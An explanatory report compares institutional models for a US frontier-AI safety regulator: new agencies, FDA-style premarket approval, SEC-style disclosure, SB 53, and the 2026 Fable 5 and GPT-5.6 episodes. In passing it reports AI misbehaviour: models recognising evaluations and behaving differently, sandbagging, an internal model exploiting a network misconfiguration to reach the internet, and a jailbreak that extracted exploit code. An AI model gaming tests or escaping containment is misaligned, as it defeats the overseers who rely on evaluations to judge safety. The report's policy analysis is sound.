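# Institutional models for an independent AI safety regulator: new agencies, existing agencies and third-party certification

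## What would an AI safety regulator do, and what should it be independent of?

An AI safety regulator checks whether frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, are safe, and can act when they are not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, known as frontier developers, train these models. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, the developer's size or test scores. Governments worry about large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers of banks and power companies. As of December 2026, no statute gives any one US federal agency the whole job of regulating AI safety. Several agencies do parts of it, some private organizations do others, and the public relies on the developers for the rest.

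### Six functions

An AI safety regulator would set standards, gain access to models, test them, decide whether they can be released, enforce the rules and investigate incidents. One body can perform all six functions, or several can share them, and much of the disagreement about AI regulators is over which body should perform which function.

A safety standard states in advance what counts as safe enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company announcement, contains a draft standard for jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. The company would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. The scheme is voluntary and unfinished, but two people who disagree about whether a finding is alarming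 could use it to identify which of the four points they disagree on.

Access covers who gets the model, when, and in what form. An outsider with an ordinary account can use the model only after release and with its safeguards on. A tester who wants to know what it could do for a determined attacker needs it earlier, may need a version with the safeguards off, and will probably want help from the developer's engineers. Testing, or evaluation, means running structured trials of what the model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it. Even a well-designed test gives unreliable results if the tester's access is inadequate.

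Someone must then use the results to decide whether to release the model fully, release it only to a few vetted customers, or not release it at all. In the United States, the developer normally makes this decision. Drug law instead requires premarket approval, meaning that a regulator must review the evidence and agree before a product can go on sale. A similar rule for AI would not cover models that a developer uses inside the company without releasing them. To close this gap, Thomas (2026) proposes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that models for internal use should also have to pass safety evaluations.

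Enforcement means imposing sanctions on developers that break rules. The sanctions Thomas has in mind range from extra testing for a borderline model to large fines and the suspension of a model already in use. Investigation begins after something goes wrong, such as a safeguard failing or a model attacking a real system. The investigator has to reconstruct events largely from the developer's records, and the findings should be used to update the standards.

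### Who would do the work

Congress could create a new agency and give it all six functions. The usual models are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the Federal Aviation Administration and, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, wants an agency that can block releases from its first day. With a new agency, the government would hold every power to bind companies, but developers would still run many of the tests and supply the evidence, as drug makers do. Thomas grants that a new agency offers the cleanest slate, but he thinks it is the hardest option to get through Congress and warns that it could take years to set up.

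Adding a division to an existing agency requires less from Congress. The functions stay public, but they can end up scattered because the division has only the powers that its host already holds or that lawmakers add. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models, can test models but cannot stop them. A different office in the department administers export controls, which can take a model off the market overnight, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

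The third model gives much of the daily work to a private body that industry pays for and, in some versions, helps to govern. The fullest form is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which writes rules for an industry and examines and penalizes its members. A government agency supervises the SRO, approves its rules, hears appeals and can overrule it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokerage firms this way under the SEC, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a version for AI. A more limited form delegates little more than testing. Third-party auditors check a developer's safety claims or certify that the developer meets a stated standard, while the government or the developer keeps the power to stop a release.

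### Independence from whom?

People who propose a regulator nearly always call it independent, but they do not always mean the same thing. The most familiar meaning is independence from the companies it oversees. A regulator that loses this independence and serves the industry rather than the public has undergone regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery. A regulator that hires from five companies, and relies on the same five to learn what the technology can do, may come to see the risks as they do. Capture can also produce strict rules. Axios reports a worry that the largest developers, which already have lawyers and technical staff, could easily handle a certification process that startups would struggle to complete.

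Independence from elected politicians depends on who can dismiss the regulator's leaders, cut its budget or tell it what to publish. Congress used to protect some agencies by limiting the president's power to fire their heads. Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove those heads at will. He concludes that a private nonprofit's board can now be better insulated from politicians than an agency can. But voters cannot correct a body that no politician can control, a problem Thomas partly acknowledges by keeping a government supervisor above the board.

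An auditor can also depend on the client who pays it. Even if a firm owns no shares in AI companies, employs nobody from them and has no dealings with government, its partners know that a harsh report could lose them next year's contract. This problem already arises under a voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Each company hires its own external auditor, with a deadline of December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

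CAISI is a government unit, and no developer can fire its staff or edit its findings, but the White House has much more control over it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the center in June 2026 to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the reported order with two senior White House officials. The White House had also removed the center's director, Collin Burns, after realizing that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by the trade publication MeriTalk. His successor resigned within three months. One could defend Burns's removal as a precaution against capture, but it also showed that the White House controls the post.

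### The summer of 2026

Donald Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules within hours of returning to office in 2025, and his administration then prioritized rapid innovation. Its attitude shifted after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, a model apparently skilled at finding security flaws in software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the model. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government signed agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

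Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the only substantive change was to cut the maximum period of early government access to a model from 90 days to 30.

The signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a process that concerns only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency draws on classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get early access and use the model to strengthen critical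 infrastructure. The 30-day window in the text comes before release to these partners, which can happen well before a public launch, although press accounts, including O'Brien's, described it as a window before public release.

All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. The disclaimer applies only to this order, however. Section 5 preserves whatever powers departments hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

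On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of partners doing defensive security work. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and Mythos had fewer. Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those already in the country. This directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) confirmed the order and the shutdown that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls for such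 a purpose.

The letter contained no details about the danger. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on weaker models, including its competitors', many identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code. These results suggest that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome. Even if the results are right, a safeguard that failed in a small way might also fail in a larger one. There was no agreed measure of severity to settle the question, which is partly why Anthropic published its draft scoring scheme.

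Anthropic and the government settled the matter by negotiation instead. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power. On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 returned the next day.

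OpenAI had meanwhile received similar but milder treatment when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed on June 26 but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the company had approval to go ahead, as *Scoop* (2026) reported. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, after what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "many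 changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The official had a point legally, since the White House had made a request and OpenAI had agreed to it. But a rival had just lost its two newest products on a Friday evening, so OpenAI had good reason to treat this as more than a request. Davis Wright Tremaine had raised the possibility of such "soft mandates" in its analysis of the June order.

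The improvised approach did get results. Anthropic's restriction lasted 18 days and OpenAI's 13, and Anthropic came out of its talks with tighter safeguards. But in both cases the government took over the release decision before anyone had finished the standard that should guide it, so neither company could have looked up beforehand what its model had to pass. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS relayed. The companies also wanted firmer rules. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a transparent process set out in statute. By the end of July, Thomas notes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a framework for federal regulation, and the White House was reviewing its own plan for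 a body modeled on FINRA.

The administration completed the voluntary framework in August and decided to show the details only to participating companies, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not find out, among other things, which models it covers.

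## How would approval before release, as the FDA requires for drugs, work for AI?

In the summer of 2026 the US government held back two AI models without a statute setting out the requirements they had to meet. Drug makers have worked under such a statute since 1938, when Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress acted after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed about a hundred people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required companies to show that a new drug worked.

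*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for premarket approval and for similar rules that apply earlier, while a company is still developing the product. Such rules matter mainly because they put the burden of proof on the company. A drug stays off the market if the evidence is missing or ambiguous, whereas an AI model normally goes on sale even then.

### How a drug gets approved

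A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA an application with the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The trial can begin if the FDA does not order a hold within 30 days and an ethics board has approved the plan.

Human trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they enroll up to several hundred patients and look for side effects and early signs of benefit. In phase 3, they enroll roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, usually assign them at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and measure an outcome fixed in advance, such as survival. The FDA's public guide to drug development estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, a third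 from phase 2, and 25% to 30% from phase 3. On those figures, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The company then applies for permission to sell the drug and submits its trial data. The FDA takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Its physicians, statisticians and chemists check the company's analysis, often from the raw data, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. For a novel drug, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or within six if the drug has priority. It sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, though it doesn't have to follow the vote. It either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing the problems with the application.

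The FDA attaches conditions to approval. It approves a drug for particular uses and controls the label's wording about those uses. It can order further studies or limit a risky drug to specially certified pharmacies. Under accelerated approval, a company can start selling a drug for a serious disease based on an early indicator, such as shrinking tumors, but must confirm the benefit afterwards.

Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer has 15 days to report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. The FDA also searches insurance and medical records for patterns that a trial of 3,000 people would be too small to reveal. It can add warnings or, after offering the company a hearing, withdraw its approval. Most companies pull a dangerous drug themselves before that happens, but one that resists can delay the withdrawal for years. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth,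 failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, and the FDA did not finish withdrawing it until April 2023.

### The same steps for a frontier model

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an AI version of this process. At the time, the US government had never delayed a model's release. The scheme covers only the largest AI projects and requires two main approvals, one to begin a large training run and another to deploy the resulting model. The regulator would continue to monitor the model after deployment. The first approval is comparable to the FDA's permission for human trials. It is required before training because a trained model can do damage before it is deployed, for example if someone steals it.

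The other steps also have counterparts, although some are loose.

| Step | Drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin | 30-day review of animal results and trial plan | Approval of a large training run, based on expected capabilities, security and planned tests |
| Trials | Three phases with growing numbers of patients | Tests by the developer, then by outside experts, then a limited release to vetted customers |
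| Application | Trial data, manufacturing details, proposed label | A safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe for a stated kind of release |
| Review | Government scientists check the analysis against a deadline | Government or approved outside testers repeat the most important tests against a deadline |
| Conditions | Label, restricted distribution, further studies | Safeguards that must stay on, limits on who gets access, further tests |
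| Monitoring | Side-effect reports, searches of medical records | Reports of incidents, jailbreaks and misuse |
| Withdrawal | Removal from sale | Switching off a hosted model |

A developer can withdraw an AI model much faster than a drug company can recall a drug, but only if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening in June, while recalled pills may stay in people's homes for years. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recover them all. A sensible approval process would therefore require much stronger evidence before a release of weights than before a hosted release. Mark and Scher treat training, publishing weights and selling access as three points at which the government could require approval.

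AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, drew a different lesson from the FDA. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West, stressed how much information the agency obtains by controlling entry to the market. A drug maker runs expensive trials and shares the results because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. The paper also pointed out that the FDA judges whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe. The two judgments are linked, since the FDA will accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. A frontier model has no single purpose to weigh its risks against. It writes software, answers medical questions and finds security flaws, so the regulator would have to approve it for everything at once or split the approval by type of user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

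Developers also change their models after release far more often than drug makers change a pill. The FDA's rules for medical devices are a better guide here. The agency lets the maker of an AI device submit a predetermined change control plan describing the updates it expects to make. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those updates without a new application each time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, 76% of them for radiology. Most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess. None used generative AI, which produces text or images. So the FDA has plenty of experience approving AI, but hardly any with systems like frontier models.

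### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed approval before release in a bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the act as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for legislation, arguing that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake. He was especially drawn to the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

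*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, describes a bill that would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and a licensing regime requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Independent verification organizations, rather than government staff, would do the testing. The bill would not displace stronger state laws. The article compares it with two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, that would also let the government block dangerous models.

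Using outside testers is the bill's largest departure from the FDA, which employs its own reviewers. One practical reason is staffing. In the commentary *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a technology writer wary of new regulation, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Private testers can pay more. But a regulator that cannot do the tests itself will find it hard to tell whether somebody else has done them well, so it would need at least a small staff able to rerun a disputed result.

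Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But formalizing it would change a good deal for developers. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and other Democrats had to write to the White House to ask what its policy was on "limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). A licensing agency, by contrast, would ordinarily have to publish its rules, give reasons for refusing a license and defend the refusal in court if the developer sued.

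Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would give it less independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the department's existing AI safety center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A licensing office there would face the same pressure, and much more would be at stake because it could keep a company's main product off the market.

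The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Schiff will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it within a month. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer so far.

### The nuclear comparison

Representative Ro Khanna, also a California Democrat, has called for an AI body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. Under its traditional procedure, a power company needs one license to build a reactor and another to operate it. NRC inspectors then work at the plant full-time. Mark and Scher add that reactors must include features that prevent accidents, and they suggest equivalents for AI, such as keeping a system disconnected from outside networks and making its weights hard to steal.

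In one way a reactor is a better comparison than a drug. An unsold drug harms nobody, but a reactor can melt down and a capable model can attack a computer network before either has any customers. The NRC can therefore step in before anyone builds a reactor, much as Salvador's first gate would for a model.

The standard reply is that nuclear licensing stifled building. According to Trump's May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to finish. Of those authorized since 1978, only two have entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they opened about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent nearly $6 billion on it, but local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the owner had agreed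 to close the plant by the time the NRC granted it a full operating license in 1989.

Licensing was not the only cause. Power companies were canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. The lack of approvals therefore partly reflects a lack of applications. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed most of the rise in US nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Some of that increase may still have come from regulation, since changing safety rules also create work for engineers and supervisors. Licensing probably made a struggling industry's problems worse.

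The AI industry has plenty of customers, so a license requirement alone would be unlikely to stop it. Delay is the greater worry. A year's wait is short compared with the 60 years a reactor can run, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two months after announcing Claude Mythos. A ten-month review on the FDA's schedule would have approved the first model long after the second had made it obsolete. Mark and Scher support approval regulation but concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, which they call the largest legal obstacle to this approach. Constitutional limits on licensing are another obstacle.

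The NRC's structure also offers less protection from politicians than Khanna might hope. The five commissioners who run it serve staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Trump still fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

### How well the FDA's gate has worked

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind of label warning) and 59 FDA safety announcements. For half of the affected drugs, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

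Nearly a third of the drugs in the study turned out to have a serious risk that years of trials had not fully revealed, so approval does not certify that a product is safe. But only three drugs were dangerous enough to be withdrawn from the market, and the FDA found and publicized the other problems because it kept monitoring the drugs after approval. An AI regulator that tested models only before release would lack much of what makes the drug system work. It would also have to find problems faster, because few frontier models stay in heavy use for four years.

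Deadlines appear to weaken the FDA's review. Congress introduced them in 1992, in a law that also let the agency charge drug companies fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals then clustered in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare. FDA staff also disputed the study's data. But Downing and colleagues, using a later set of drugs and a broader measure of harm, found safety events 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to their deadline.

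Neither study proves that haste caused the harm. A drug with puzzling results may keep reviewers busy until the deadline, and it might have caused trouble however long they took. Still, the pattern is a warning for AI, where commercial pressure for a quick answer would be greater. One remedy would be to pause the deadline when the tester finds something unexplained.

A second problem is that fees can give companies influence over their regulator. Industry now pays for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, according to the agency's budget summaries, and the fee for a full application is more than $4 million. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval, but the industry has influence in a more indirect way. Every five years the agency negotiates with the industry over the fees and the review times it will aim for in return, and Congress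 then writes the fees into law. The FDA deals with hundreds of drug companies, while an AI regulator would depend on a handful of developers, any one of which could supply a noticeable share of its budget. Congress could reduce that dependence by setting the fees itself and not tying them to review times.

Requiring approval also does harm that is harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness cut the number of new drugs reaching the market by more than half. Other economists replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too, so the law could not explain the whole fall. Regulators face hearings and bad press for approving harmful products but rarely for delaying useful ones, which pushes them towards caution over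 time. AI developers would have good reason to expect the same from an AI regulator.

### No agreed test for a dangerous model

The FDA can review drugs by a deadline because people broadly agree on what a drug trial should measure. If a heart drug is meant to prevent deaths, researchers give it to half of a large group and count the deaths in each half. The company can know in advance what result it needs.

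AI has no equivalent to the FDA's drug approval process. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that a proposed federal framework relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The missing pieces included evaluation methods, a supply of certified assessors, and ways to measure two of the gravest risks: loss of human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The institute expected these to take years to develop. It warned against first passing the parts of a law that could take effect quickly, above all preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, because states could lose their rules before the federal ones worked. The MONITOR Act avoids this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

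Tests are better developed for some dangers than for others. An evaluator can give a model software with a known flaw and see whether the model writes a working attack. It is much harder to test how a model will behave on a long task with real tools and nobody watching. An approval process could start with the dangers that evaluators can measure, but developers and the public might then take a license as proof that a model is safe in general.

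When the tests are this immature, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The drug rule, applied strictly, would block every frontier model, because no developer could prove that its model was safe. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, nearly every model would pass. In practice officials would use their judgment, and two officials could disagree about the same results. Critics raised this problem with the improvised system of summer 2026, and a statute would not fix it without better tests.

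Unlike a tumor in a drug trial, an AI model may behave better because it is being tested. Rost notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, and he argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

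A model that suspects it is being tested might behave just as well in real use, but the tester cannot tell, because a safe model and a strategic one would both behave well during the test. Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model that writes a working attack has shown that it can. But a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

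### Counting the errors

A simple example shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of them dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real rates for any frontier AI test.

The test catches 4 of the 5 dangerous models and misses 1. It also flags 5% of the 95 safe models, or 4.75 on average. So the regulator holds back about nine models, slightly more than half of them safe. About 91 models pass, and 1 of them is dangerous, so requiring approval cuts the risk that a released model is dangerous from 5% to 1.1%.

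Now suppose models learn to recognize the test, and it catches only 40% of the dangerous ones. It still flags as many safe models, but 3 dangerous ones get through. The regulator could make the test stricter. If that brought the catch rate back up to 80% but raised the false alarm rate to 20%, the test would hold back 19 safe models to stop 4 dangerous ones.

| Version of the test | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
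|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (catches 80%, false alarms 5%) | 4 | 1 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Weakened (catches 40%, false alarms 5%) | 2 | 3 | 4.75 | 30% |
| Stricter (catches 80%, false alarms 20%) | 4 | 1 | 19 | 17% |

The weakened test would be hard to spot from outside, because the regulator would still hold back about seven models instead of nine. Officials would learn of the extra misses only if the released models caused harm that somebody traced back to them, which is another reason to keep monitoring after approval.

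Adding a second test helps only if it makes mistakes for different reasons than the first. Suppose the regulator goes back to the original test, adds another just as good, and holds back any model that fails either. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the second catches 80% of the dangerous models the first missed, and the expected number missed falls from 1 to 0.2. The number of safe models flagged roughly doubles, to about 9. But if the missed model passed because it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, the second test may miss it too, and the extra false alarms would then bring no benefit.

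Whether any of these trade-offs is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged model. If the developer has to spend three more weeks on testing, even 19 false alarms might be acceptable to stop one model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Permanently banning 19 safe models would be much harder to defend. The FDA tells companies what is wrong and lets them apply again, so a false alarm does fairly little harm if the second review is quick.

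### Models that developers never release

Approval before release would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, even if the test at release were perfect. This gap hardly matters for drugs, because a drug company has little use for a drug it cannot sell. But an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and train the next model, so the model may be very valuable even without customers.

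Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI held internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Lorica describes an example from September, when an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An approval process that began with an application for release would not yet have covered that model.

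Requiring approval before release might widen the gap between the models developers use internally and the ones they release. If approval is slow or uncertain, a developer has more reason to keep its best model for internal research, where it faces no review. The public would see fewer new models and could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

Several proposals try to close the gap. Salvador's training gate would bring in the regulator before the model exists, but the decision would rest on forecasts because there would be nothing to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in September to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would require this. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's license only as a condition of release.

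Lorica finds it reasonable to require a test before a developer uses a model to build its successor, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model was safe enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make developers deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a lab's own training systems.

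Internal use is also much harder to define than a sale. A drug reaches the market on a particular date, but engineers may start using a model while it is still in training, first for small experiments and later for most of their work. The regulator would have to decide at what point approval becomes necessary, and it would need people inside the company to notice when a developer had passed that point.

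## How would disclosure and inspection, as the SEC practises them, work for AI?

A regulator can find out what happens inside a company without approving its products. The SEC has worked this way since the 1930s. A company can sell shares in almost any business, however risky, provided it tells buyers the truth. According to SEC guidance, the agency's staff may check whether a filing meets the disclosure rules but do not decide whether a security is a "good" investment. A seller who tells buyers that the SEC has approved a security breaks the law (15 U.S.C. § 77w). A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from advertising a government filing as proof that its model was safe.

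### How the SEC works

A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, that describes its business, finances and risks. SEC staff send questions, the company amends the document, and sales can begin once the staff declare it effective. After that, the company publishes quarterly and annual reports and announces certain major events within four business days. An outside accounting firm audits its yearly accounts. The company generally has to disclose what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

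The SEC mainly inspects, or "examines", firms that handle other people's money, such as brokers and investment advisers. Examiners can demand trading records and emails, interview staff and arrive unannounced. They then list the problems for the firm to fix or pass the case to the enforcement division. In fiscal 2020 they examined about 15% of registered investment advisers. The SEC questions ordinary listed companies about their filings but does not routinely visit them, so a law that copied only the rules for selling shares would give an AI regulator no inspectors. To provide for inspections, the law would have to treat AI developers more like brokers.

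The SEC also pays whistleblowers for information. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The agency has paid out more than $2 billion in these awards. The SEC can sue a company for false statements, recover illegal profits and ask a court to bar executives from running listed companies. Investors can sue for their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

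### California's SB 53

California has applied part of this approach to AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places most of its duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Disclosure | Who makes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
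| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add a summary of risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
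| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |

In the framework, the developer explains how it handles catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must cover, among other things, the test results that would count as dangerous, the use of outside testers and the protection of model weights. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for any of these, so each developer writes its own rules and must then follow them.

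A large developer that breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Only the state attorney general can sue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of its sales. A lawsuit could still hurt a developer by exposing its internal records or frightening customers.

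California left out inspection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers submit their reports through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but SB 53 does not provide for anyone to check them against the developers' records.

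SB 53's whistleblower rules are also narrower than the SEC's. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people they protect. SB 53's special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep California's general protection when they report a violation of the law, but an engineer who notices a danger that breaks no law may have none. California offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if it paid the SEC's top rate of 30%, a tip that led to the maximum penalty for one violation would earn $300,000, which is unlikely to tempt someone holding valuable stock in the company.

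### SB 53's first year

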